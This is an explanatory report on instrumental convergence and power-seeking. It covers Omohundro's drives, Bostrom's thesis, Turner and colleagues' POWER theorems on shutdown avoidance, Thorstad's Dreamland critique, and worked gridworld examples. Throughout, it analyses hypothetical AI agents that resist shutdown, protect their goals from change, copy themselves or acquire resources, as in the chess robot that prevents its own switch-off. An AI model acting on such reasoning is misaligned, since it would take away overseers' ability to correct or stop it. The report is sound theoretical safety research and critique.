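# Instrumental convergence and power-seeking in far-sighted agents: the theory and its gridworld tests

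## The argument and the concepts it uses

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open. It comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence, where people use it to argue that a machine with a harmless purpose could still come into conflict with those around it. But the claim applies to anything that plans, and an example as simple as a building with locked doors can show how it works.

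Suppose two robots share an office building. One waters the plants and the other scans old paper files. The plants and filing cabinets are in rooms on every floor, and on any given day some of those rooms are locked. Only one master key opens them all, and a robot without it has to wait for somebody to open a locked door. So each robot has a reason to take the key, although neither was given the job of getting it, and once one robot has it, the other can reach fewer rooms than it might otherwise.

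Watering plants is the first robot's *terminal goal* (many authors write "final goal"), meaning that the robot values it for its own sake. Holding the key is an *instrumental goal*, which the robot pursues only because it helps with watering the plants. The scanning robot has a different terminal goal but the same instrumental goal. The argument that this leads the robots to compete for the key has five steps.

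1. The agent chooses its actions for the outcomes it expects from them, which makes it a *consequentialist agent*. A robot that followed a fixed route past the open rooms would never go looking for the key.
2. It cares about outcomes far ahead. If the plant robot's whole task were one fern in the lobby, a detour for the key would be wasted time.
3. Some positions help with most goals. The key is useful for watering and for scanning, and it would be just as useful for cleaning windows or delivering post.
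4. So the agent tends to move to those positions. Usefulness alone doesn't guarantee this: the key has to be worth the trip, and the robot must have no stronger reason to leave it on its hook.
5. Some of those positions limit what other agents can do. Here everything hangs on there being a single key. If a locksmith cuts a second one, the conflict disappears and the other four steps stay exactly as they were.

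### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The modern form of the idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) named four "natural drives" of self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The better-known *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) followed within weeks, with a longer list, and appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. It argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. They will make their goals explicit as a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for its desirability, and they will come close to behaving like the rational agents of economics. They will protect the utility function from modification, and the mechanism that measures utility from corruption. They will also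 protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean only a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, which is a very bad outcome by its own measure, so it will act to prevent that. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot protects its goal for the same reason, resisting an attempt to make it value checkers as well because it would then play less chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the self-protection argument to a sentence that a nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends, and expressed some exasperation that very smart adults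 still disputed it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the argument in general form a few years later, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if achieving it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many situations. The instrumental convergence thesis is that there are several such values, and Bostrom infers from it that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

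Bostrom discusses five convergent instrumental goals. Self-preservation lets an agent keep working toward its goal. Goal-content integrity means keeping its terminal goals unchanged so that its future self continues to pursue them. Cognitive enhancement leads to better decisions. Technological perfection yields more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values, and resource acquisition supplies the inputs. Several of these goals depend on the agent's situation. An agent that can consult reliable experts may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, provided that its goal survives in the others.

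The two lists overlap heavily but differ on rationality. Omohundro argues that an agent with inconsistent preferences is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. He concludes that a system able to rewrite itself will fix such inconsistencies if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom considers a similar argument about inconsistent beliefs, in which a bookmaker offers a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and finds that it gives no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that doesn't bet, loses little. This matters for the first of the five steps, because if the pressure towards consistency is weaker than Omohundro supposed, we cannot assume that capable systems will become consistent maximisers of a single function.

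Neither author's argument requires the machine to want power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the concept plays little explicit role in either text; later writers introduced it as a heading that could cover survival, resources and most of the other instrumental goals. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. An agent can have a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Similarly, most people file their tax returns without having a drive to file, because filing keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with nearly anything else they want to do.

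The argument also doesn't require the agent to be hostile. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only terminal goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. People might be threats, and they are made of matter the AI could use. The danger arises because the AI's goal leaves people out. Similarly, the plant robot can lock the scanning robot out of half the building without having any goal that concerns the scanning robot.

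Bostrom's statement uses the word "implying" to move from a claim about usefulness to a claim about behaviour, but the first claim doesn't establish the second. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the two. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because those goals also include other people's welfare and the rule of law. A third, much stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that agents would pursue such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish this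 claim.

Formal models answer part of this objection by putting everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, into one function. Researchers can then work out for how many such functions the best plan includes taking the key. This method cannot determine which functions real agents will have.

The strongest cases in *The Superintelligent Will* concern a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. Bostrom acknowledges another gap in the argument, which is that when an agent may face others of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. A late starter might find that its competitors have already taken everything within reach. The two robots face this kind of competition, as do the simulated pairs of agents that researchers have since put on small grids.

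### States, rewards and discounting in a three-cell corridor

Testing any of this mathematically requires a model in which words like "goal" and "far ahead" have exact meanings. The model is usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A robot in a corridor of three cells (left, middle and right) is a simple example with all the parts of an MDP.

The *state* is everything the model includes about the world, which here is only the cell the robot is in. The *actions* are to step left, step right or stay. The *transitions* are the rules for where each action leads. A step right from the left cell leads to the middle one, and a step into the wall at either end leaves the robot where it was. Transitions can involve chance (on a slippery floor, one step in ten might fail), but the probabilities may depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there, a restriction called the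 Markov property.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. "Step right everywhere" and "go to the middle and stay there" are both policies. With three actions available in each of three cells, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible policies.

The *reward function* represents the terminal goal by assigning a number to each thing the agent might value. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lets the reward depend on both the state and the action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler reward that depends only on the state. The robot's reward here also depends only on its state. It receives 0.6 for each time step it spends in the left cell, 0 in the middle cell, and 1 in the right cell.

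The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and about 90% at γ = 0.99. A reward a hundred steps away keeps almost none of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 37% at γ = 0.99. An agent with γ close to 1 is called *far-sighted*. When γ = 0, the best policy takes the largest reward available at the next step.

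The *value* of a state under a given policy is the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

Here s₀ is the present state, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on; where chance is involved, the value is an average. Suppose the robot starts in the left cell. It can stay there and collect 0.6 at every step, or it can give up one step's reward to cross the empty middle cell and then collect 1 at every step. At γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.2 and crossing 1.1, so the robot should stay. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 6 and crossing 8.7, so it should cross. The two options are worth the same at γ = 0.6. The robot's terminal goal is the same throughout because the rewards don't change, only the weight given to future rewards.

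An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats from any state, and the value it achieves from a state is the *optimal value* of that state. At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy is to head right and stay there, and the optimal values of the three cells are 8.7, 9 and 10. Both follow from the corridor and the rewards, so finding them doesn't require building or training a robot. A trained agent might not behave the same way. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about optimal policies and leave the extension to learned policies to future work.

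A discount factor also can't be converted into seconds or years until one knows how long a step lasts. How far ahead an agent has reason to look depends on its goal as well, because the goal may be one it can complete. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) discuss the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. They agree, but note that if fetching coffee is a machine's only goal, survival is useful to it only until it has fetched the coffee. They are concerned only about goals that apply over long periods and at large scales.

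Suppose one cell in the corridor holds a reward, but the agent doesn't know which one. The middle cell is the best place to wait, because no other cell is more than one step away. Turner and colleagues' POWER measure makes such comparisons exact by averaging over many possible reward functions.

### Gridworlds

A *gridworld* extends the corridor to two dimensions. Leike and colleagues describe a chessboard-like grid in which the agent occupies one cell at a time and can move to any of the four adjacent cells unless a wall or other obstacle blocks it. Their grids are at most ten cells by ten. If only the agent's position matters, a pair of coordinates can describe a state, and *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) defines states this way.

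Small gridworlds appeal to theorists because a computer can list every state and work out optimal behaviour exactly. One common method starts by giving every cell a value of zero. It then replaces each cell's value with the cell's reward plus γ times the highest value among the cells the agent can reach in one step, and repeats this until the values stop changing. In the corridor, the final values are 8.7, 9 and 10. If an agent that follows the resulting policy takes a detour to get a key, poor training can't be the explanation.

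Experimenters who train agents also favor gridworlds, for related reasons. Leike and colleagues write that the learning problem is very simple and that there are fewer confounding factors. *GriddlyJS* (2022), a paper on a tool for building such environments, adds that discrete states and actions drastically reduce the computation needed while keeping problems like planning and interaction between several agents. But a gridworld cannot directly represent the continuous movements of many robotics simulations. Some gridworlds also have too many states to list, such as the dungeon game NetHack, which the same paper counts as a gridworld.

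Leike and colleagues also propose their grids as minimal safety checks, arguing that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. But good behaviour on a grid of a hundred squares is only weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

The collection leaves out problems with several agents because these proved harder to specify. Adding a second agent to the grid multiplies the number of states, since each state must record where both agents are. A three-by-three grid still has only 81 states, nine positions for one agent times nine for the other, if they may share a cell. For any given policy of the first agent, a program can compute the second agent's best reply from all 81 states and repeat this for thousands of reward functions.

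## Measuring power, and why most goals favour open options

Turner and colleagues quantify judgements like the one about waiting in the middle of the corridor. They start from philosophers' dispositional view, which treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money gives people power because it helps with many different projects, while being in a prison cell reduces their power by interfering with nearly all of them.

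### The POWER formula

The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) measures how well an agent can do from state s under reward function R and discount factor γ. Averaging it over many reward functions gives a rough measure of power, but this measure has two faults. It includes R(s), which the agent cannot affect because it is already in state s. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

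Turner and colleagues correct both faults in a measure they call POWER, with capitals to separate it from the everyday word:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards still to come, γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … The weights in that sum add up to γ/(1−γ), so the factor (1−γ)/γ rescales them to add up to 1, which puts POWER on the same scale as the rewards. POWER is the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect from the next step onwards, with earlier steps weighted more heavily, averaged over the goals it might have.

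The corridor's rewards were 0.6, 0 and 1, and at γ = 0.9 the optimal value of the left cell was 8.7. Subtracting the cell's reward of 0.6 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9. The same calculation gives 1 for both the middle and right cells, so for this goal the middle is no better than the right.

The middle cell's advantage appears only after averaging over possible rewards. If each cell's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the highest of the three rewards is 3/4 on average. From the middle, the robot can go straight to the cell with the highest reward and stay there, so the middle cell's POWER is 0.75. An end cell's POWER is slightly lower, about 0.738 at γ = 0.9, because the far end is two steps away.

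Turner and colleagues prove a general result that explains why the gap is so small. If an agent can move between two states in one certain step, in either direction, the two states' POWER differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. For neighbouring cells in the corridor that limit is 0.1, and it shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. For a far-sighted agent, large differences in POWER therefore come from steps it can't undo.

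### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In the main example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the agent starts in a state where it can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. It can't reverse any of these choices. Each room has two places beyond its entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place or move freely between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, because the other sends it back at the next step. Every state again has a random reward between 0 and 1.

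After shutdown, the agent has only one possible future, in which it collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2 at any discount factor. From either place in the right-hand room, the agent can collect the higher of two rewards from the next step onwards. The higher of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER there is 2/3.

The left-hand room takes a little more work. Call the reward of the resting place a and the reward of the other place b. If a is larger, the agent stays where it is and collects a at every step. If b is larger, it can do no better than alternate, collecting b, a, b, a and so on, which comes to (b + γa)/(1+γ) per step once the weights add up to 1. Staying is worth a, which is the same as (a + γa)/(1+γ). So in both cases the agent gets the larger of a and b, plus γa, all divided by 1+γ. The larger of the two averages 2/3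 and a averages 1/2, which gives the resting place

POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ)

At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.588, between the values for shutdown and for the right-hand room. An agent that can visit a second place but not stay there has some extra control over its future, though less than an agent that can choose where to stay.

All these figures depend on the distribution the rewards are drawn from. If the only reward were for being shut down, shutdown would have the highest POWER. The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so it can overstate the power of a less skilled agent. For example, buying the winning lottery ticket is a possible policy, but we wouldn't normally say that a person has the power to win the lottery.

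Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER for limited agents, which replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows how to find. Their example is a world with five final states, two of which are reached by two particular actions among an astronomical number of others. With random rewards between 0 and 1, and as γ approaches 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. It gets 3/4 once it has learned to reach three of the final states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. The agent gains power by learning, even though the world hasn't changed, which fits Bostrom's claim that cognitive enhancement helps with most goals.

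An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Seeking POWER is therefore a comparison between actions, and an agent can seek POWER at one step and give it up at the next. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, gives the example of a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. Asking whether the clown gained power isn't useful, because the theft sought POWER and burning the money gave it up. Most agents with a goal eventually do something similar, because they gather money or options in order to spend them.

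*Empowerment*, an older measure from information theory, doesn't involve goals. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about its state n steps later. In a deterministic world with discrete states, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps, so an agent that could be in any of eight cells has an empowerment of three bits. Turner and colleagues object that somebody has to choose n, and that in some worlds the measure keeps switching between two values as n grows. It can also miss how choices combine. Suppose an agent passes through one of two rooms on its way to one of two gardens. If each room opens onto both gardens, the agent makes two choices, but if each room opens onto a different garden, it makes only one. Empowerment is the same in both layouts, because the agent can reach two places at each step. POWER is higher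 when each room opens onto both gardens, because the agent can then have the better room and the better garden. Turner and colleagues accept that a modified version of empowerment could handle such cases.

### Counting the rearrangements of a goal

An earlier version of the theory assumed that every state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution, but few real goals fit that assumption. Turner and colleagues replaced it with an argument from symmetry, in which they first describe what an agent can do separately from what it wants.

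A *visit distribution* lists how many steps a policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted as usual. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, a robot that starts on the left and heads right has a visit distribution of 1 for the left cell, 0.9 for the middle and 8.1 for the right. Multiplying these by the rewards of 0.6, 0 and 1 and summing gives the policy's value, 8.7. A robot that stays on the left has the distribution 10, 0, 0 and a value of 6. The lists don't depend on the rewards, so the set of all lists available from a state can serve as an inventory of the agent's options there. Some of these options never matter. For example, alternating between the two places in the right-hand room is never strictly better than resting in one of them, whatever the rewards.

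One set of options contains a *copy* of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. From the resting place on the left, the agent can rest or alternate. Swapping the names of the two places on the left with those of the two places on the right turns both of these into options in the right-hand room. So the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room's options, and the agent there can also move across and rest in the other place, which has no counterpart on the left.

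Now take any reward function R for which the left is the better place to be. Swap the rewards of the same pairs of states and call the new function R′. Every plan on the left has a twin on the right that earns under R′ exactly what the original earned under R. The right is therefore worth at least as much under R′ as the left was under R. It also follows that the left can't be worth more under R′ than the right was under R, because each plan on the left now earns what its twin on the right used to earn. Putting these together:

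V*_R′(right) ≥ V*_R(left) > V*_R(right) ≥ V*_R′(left)

So R′ favours the right. Making the same swap again restores R, so each function that favours the left is paired with a different one that favours the right. Functions that favour the left can therefore never be a majority.

Turner and colleagues define "most" precisely so that they can state this as a theorem. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is strictly true for at least as many functions as it is strictly false. Ties count for neither side. The definition also works for probability distributions over reward functions, so the theorems apply whether we know an agent's goal exactly or are only guessing at it.

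A small case shows the count at work. A robot can shut down for good, or it can stay on and settle in either the library or the workshop. The discount factor is near 1, so whatever the robot earns on the way hardly counts. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can go to the three final states in six ways:

| Shutdown | Library | Workshop | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
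| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, go to the library |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, go to the workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, go to the library |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, go to the workshop |

Staying on is best in four of the six arrangements, because those four put the highest reward in the library or the workshop. The other two put it in the shutdown state. In each of those two, swapping the shutdown reward with the library's produces an arrangement that favours staying on, and swapping it with the workshop's produces a different arrangement that also does. None of the six includes a reward for being switched on as such.

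With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one arrangement in 100. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves lower bounds of this kind, under which the share of goals that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake. The informal account gives an example from noughts and crosses against an opponent with fixed replies. In one position, five moves end the game at once and a sixth leads to five other final positions. If each of the ten endings has a random reward and the agent is far-sighted, the sixth move has a 50% chance of being best and each of the others has a 10% chance.

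### The theorems and their conditions

By the theorem on POWER, if the options at one state contain a copy of all the options that matter at another, then the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions of bounded rewards, at every discount factor γ. If the first state also has an option that matters outside the copy, as the right-hand room does, the reverse claim is false for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

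A companion theorem compares two actions at the same state, where the options that follow the first action contain a copy of those that follow the second. It has two conclusions, and each comes with its own condition:

- The action with more options seeks more POWER for most reward distributions, provided that the agent can't return to its present state after taking the narrower action.
- It is also optimal at least as often as the narrower action for most distributions, provided that the agent has no third way into the states that lie beyond the two actions.

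Going right rather than left in the two-room example meets both conditions. Turner and colleagues suggest that the theorem also applies to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so most goals should favour leaving it alone, at least for now.

Most distributions give the left-hand room at least as much POWER as shutdown, and most give the right-hand room at least as much as the left-hand room, but these needn't be the same distributions. It therefore doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three in that order.

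The condition about copies is hard to satisfy because the two sets of options have to match step for step. It gets easier at the limit γ = 1, where the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, so its route doesn't matter. The comparison is then between the patterns the agent can settle into, such as resting in one state or going round a loop. Suppose one group of patterns contains a copy of another, and neither group shares any states with the remaining patterns that matter. For most reward distributions, the agent ends up in the larger group at least as often as in the smaller one.

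The result on shutdown follows from this. Suppose there are at least two states in which the agent could stay for ever, and pick any one of them. For most reward distributions, agents that maximise average reward end up somewhere other than the chosen state at least as often as they end up in it. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim is false. This means little for an ordinary place, since a robot with no reason to stand in the centre of a room for ever may still walk through it many times a day. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so one that is going to end up anywhere else must never enter it. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a "game over" state, while an agent that stays alive can settle into thousands of other patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

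These results apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. The shutdown result is proved only for γ = 1. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is slightly lower, but Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but none of their theorems covers this.

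The action most likely to be optimal can lead to a state with less POWER, even though POWER measures the ability to do well. In an example from the paper's appendix, with random rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Everything the agent could settle into from the state with less POWER is also available from the one with more, but for most goals going through the latter is a detour. The two measures can disagree because POWER averages how well agents with different goals could do, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals favour it.

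### Dreamland

The shutdown result depends on shutdown being one state among many. In a thought experiment called the Dreamland Problem, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states, each a single step from all the others, which the agent can enter but never leave. Nothing in Dreamland affects the outside world, and each of its states could stand for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. The theorem on actions then gives the reassuring result that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering either room.

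The same thing happens to the robot with the library and the workshop. If ten Dreamland states replace shutdown, the robot has twelve places where it can settle, and the rewards from 1 to 12 can be spread over them in any order. The highest reward is in Dreamland in ten out of every twelve arrangements. The share of arrangements that favour the rooms falls from four in six to one in six, although the rooms have not changed.

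Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could easily remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland and letting them retire there. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that one Dreamland state is much like another, and would value the whole network about as much as plain shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but accepting it means giving up the style of counting that produced the shutdown result. If ten similar states deserve no more weight than one, we can infer little about how many agents would avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

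Adding states to the world is a weaker remedy than it looks, because it changes the proportion of arrangements without changing any particular agent's goal. A robot that values only watered plants has no more reason to enter a Dreamland of ten thousand states than to shut down. That weakens the first half of Thorstad's dilemma, but it also supports the broader complaint that a count over rearranged goals is little evidence about any one agent. Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. A single permutation swaps the two values, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have grown up with them swapped.

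Any reply has to say what counts as a separate state. Turner takes this up in the essay *MDPs are not subjective*, which quotes an objection close to Thorstad's. If a student writes up every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog's text in the state, then no two histories ever lead to the same state. The map of the world becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same POWER. Turner answers that the modeller can't choose the states freely, because they follow from how the agent's designers encode its observations and actions, together with how the task works. Saying that Pac-Man's "game over" is five googolplex different states is a claim about that encoding, and the claim is false. Turner concedes that if it were true, and reward functions could distinguish all those states, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

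This answers the objection that the count is subjective, at least when we know what the agent observes. But the theorem still depends on details that seem unrelated to danger. If a "game over" screen let the dead player choose among a million wallpapers, each choice would count as a different way to be dead. In a review posted under *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, John Wentworth criticises the underlying model for a related reason. Each state describes the entire world as one block, so the model has no natural way to represent the world's parts, resources, or several agents competing for the same thing. Wentworth would rather start from the fact that distant events usually depend on only a few nearby variables, such as the resource counts in a strategy game, and expects agents to compete for control of those variables. Turner replied that Wentworth was right.

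The best defence against Dreamland also requires a judgement about which rewards are plausible. The permutation count gives each of the ten Dreamland states an independent reward. A goal that ranks counting the fourth sheep far above counting the fifth is mathematically possible, but it is hard to see why anyone would build an agent with it. If we count only reward functions that treat all ten states alike, Dreamland has a single value again and the robot should stay on in four arrangements out of six. Restricting the count to plausible goals can also work against the theorem. If every plausible goal were indifferent between the library and the workshop, the count would be one arrangement for staying on and one for shutting down.

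Turner and colleagues' definition gives equal weight to every arrangement of the rewards, though they acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find arrangements that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that Turner and colleagues need to argue for this difficulty rather than assume it. Without such an argument, the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement.

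The conclusion that real agents would resist shutdown therefore also requires the premise that their goals are likely to distinguish between many ways of staying on and few ways of being off. This is believable for a machine that observes nothing once it is off, and whose owners want it for jobs it can only do while running. But these reasons come from facts about machines and the jobs people give them, which the permutation count can't establish.

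## Why long horizons and outcome-based goals matter

The count of the robot's six possible goals assumed a discount factor near 1, so only the place where the robot settled mattered. With a lower discount factor, what happens on the way there also matters. The following example, created for this report, shows how much difference that makes.

### An off button and a hub

A robot has two buttons. "Off" takes it to a permanent state, which it can never leave. "On" takes it to a hub for one step, after which it must move to one of n other permanent states. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

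Call the reward of the off state x, the hub's reward h, and the highest of the n rewards beyond the hub m. With the discount weights scaled to add up to 1, "off" is worth x and "on" is worth (1−γ)h + γm. "On" is the better choice when this blend is larger than x. Because x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below some number in that range is the number itself. The chance that "on" is optimal is therefore just the average size of the blend. The hub's reward averages 1/2 and the highest of n rewards averages n/(n+1), which gives

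chance that "on" is optimal = (1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1)

| Permanent states beyond the hub | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 99 | 50% | 74.5% | 94.1% | 99% |

At γ = 0 the robot compares one random reward with another, so either action is equally likely to be optimal, whatever lies beyond the hub. In the top row this is true at every discount factor. Patience does change what many individual robots in that row should do. For example, a robot with a good hub and a poor final state should press "on" if it is impatient and "off" if it is patient. But just as many robots switch the other way. A long horizon produces a tendency only where one action leads to more options than the other.

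Extra options also make little difference to an agent that heavily discounts the future. As n grows, the chance that "on" is optimal approaches (1+γ)/2, so at γ = 0.5 it can't exceed 75% even with a million states beyond the hub. Distance weakens the effect further, because replacing the hub with a corridor of k cells changes γ to γᵏ in the formula. With three final states at the end of a ten-cell corridor, "on" is optimal for about 59% of goals at γ = 0.9 and 73% at γ = 0.99.

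A longer horizon does not always make robots less willing to switch themselves off. If the robot could step straight from the start into any of the four permanent states, "off" would be best for a quarter of goals at every discount factor, including zero, because all four states are one step away. If the n states lay behind the "off" button, as they do in Thorstad's Dreamland, the formula would give the chance that "off" is optimal, so patience would make robots more willing to switch themselves off.

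### From far-sighted agents to any discount factor

Turner and colleagues started with the case in the right-hand column of this table. Their paper, which first appeared in 2019 under the title *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Then, as γ approaches 1, the chance that an agent ends up in a given group of permanent states approaches that group's share of all the permanent states the agent can reach. In the example, three of the four permanent states lie beyond the hub, which is why the figure is 75%.

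The early version applied this to an agent that will end up in shutdown unless it takes preventive action. It concluded that prevention is optimal for most far-sighted agents, however complicated it is. In the limit of far-sightedness, the route doesn't matter, so even a very long detour doesn't leave the agent worse off.

At lower discount factors, the delay before an agent can choose among more options can outweigh the benefit of having them. In one early example, an agent in one position can choose immediately between two permanent states, while an agent in another must wait a step before choosing among three. The first position has a POWER of 2/3. The second has a POWER of (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is larger only if the discount factor γ is above 2/3.

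Turner called infinite far-sightedness "a pretty unrealistic assumption" in the essay *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* (2020). The existing theorems covered only the two extremes of the discount factor γ. In the essay's example, a character called Frank picks up gems, some of which open more choices later than others. At γ = 0 he is equally likely to start with any gem, and at γ = 1 he is equally likely to finish in any final state. For values in between, a direct calculation requires measuring the set of reward functions that satisfy a complicated system of inequalities, even in tiny worlds.

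Turner avoided the calculation by using an early form of the symmetry argument. The blue gem gives Frank every option that a red gem does and some others, so it is more likely to be the best start. The essay still assumed independent, identically distributed rewards, and Turner removed its proof sketches for other distributions because the real theorems differed from what he had expected. Later versions of the paper dropped the assumption by counting rearrangements of a goal, and they also removed "Farsighted" from the title.

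At ordinary discount factors, the later theorems still require one set of options to contain a step-for-step copy of the other. The hub example doesn't meet this requirement. Pressing "off" takes the robot to its resting place at the next step, but pressing "on" takes it through the hub first, and no renaming of states turns one path into the other. If the robot may stay in the hub for good, "off" and the hub can swap names, so the copy exists and the theorem applies at every γ. In this version, with three states beyond the hub, the chance that "on" is optimal is 0.5 + 0.3γ.

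If the robot isn't allowed to stay in place, the claim about "most" rearrangements is false at γ = 0.5. Take the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.9, 0.6 and 0 and distribute them among the off state, the hub and the three states beyond it. There are 20 ways to fill the off state and the hub, and the robot can then reach the best of the three remaining rewards through the hub. "Off" is better in 11 of the 20. Most of these rewards are high, so "off" often leads straight to a good one, whereas a low reward at the hub can make the other route worse. The table's 62.5% is correct as an average over uniformly random rewards, but the theorems have to hold for every set of rewards. When γ is close enough to 1, the hub's reward no longer affects which option is better, and "off" is better in only 5 of the 20.

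The results that compare the places where an agent could settle but ignore the route there, including the shutdown result, require the discount factor γ to be at or near 1. How near it must be depends on the rewards and the length of the route.

### POWER maps of a grid and a maze

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, published what he believed were the first experiments on POWER, in a series of posts written with help from Simon Suo. The first set of experiments has only one agent. A program draws each gridworld cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It then computes the optimal values by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell's value from those of its neighbours, so the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error. After doing this for many reward functions, the program averages the results to get the POWER of each cell.

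The smallest grid is three cells by three. An agent in a corner may be four steps from its best cell, while one in the centre is never more than two steps away. The centre had the most POWER and the corners had the least. We can check this ranking by hand for an extremely short-sighted agent, because only the next step counts. An agent that can reach k cells in one step, including the one it is in, has a POWER of about k/(k+1), which is 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 at the middle of a side and 5/6 in the centre.

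The same rule explains the results from Harris's second grid, a maze. For a short-sighted agent, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. It was roughly the same at every junction, whether near the edge or in the middle.

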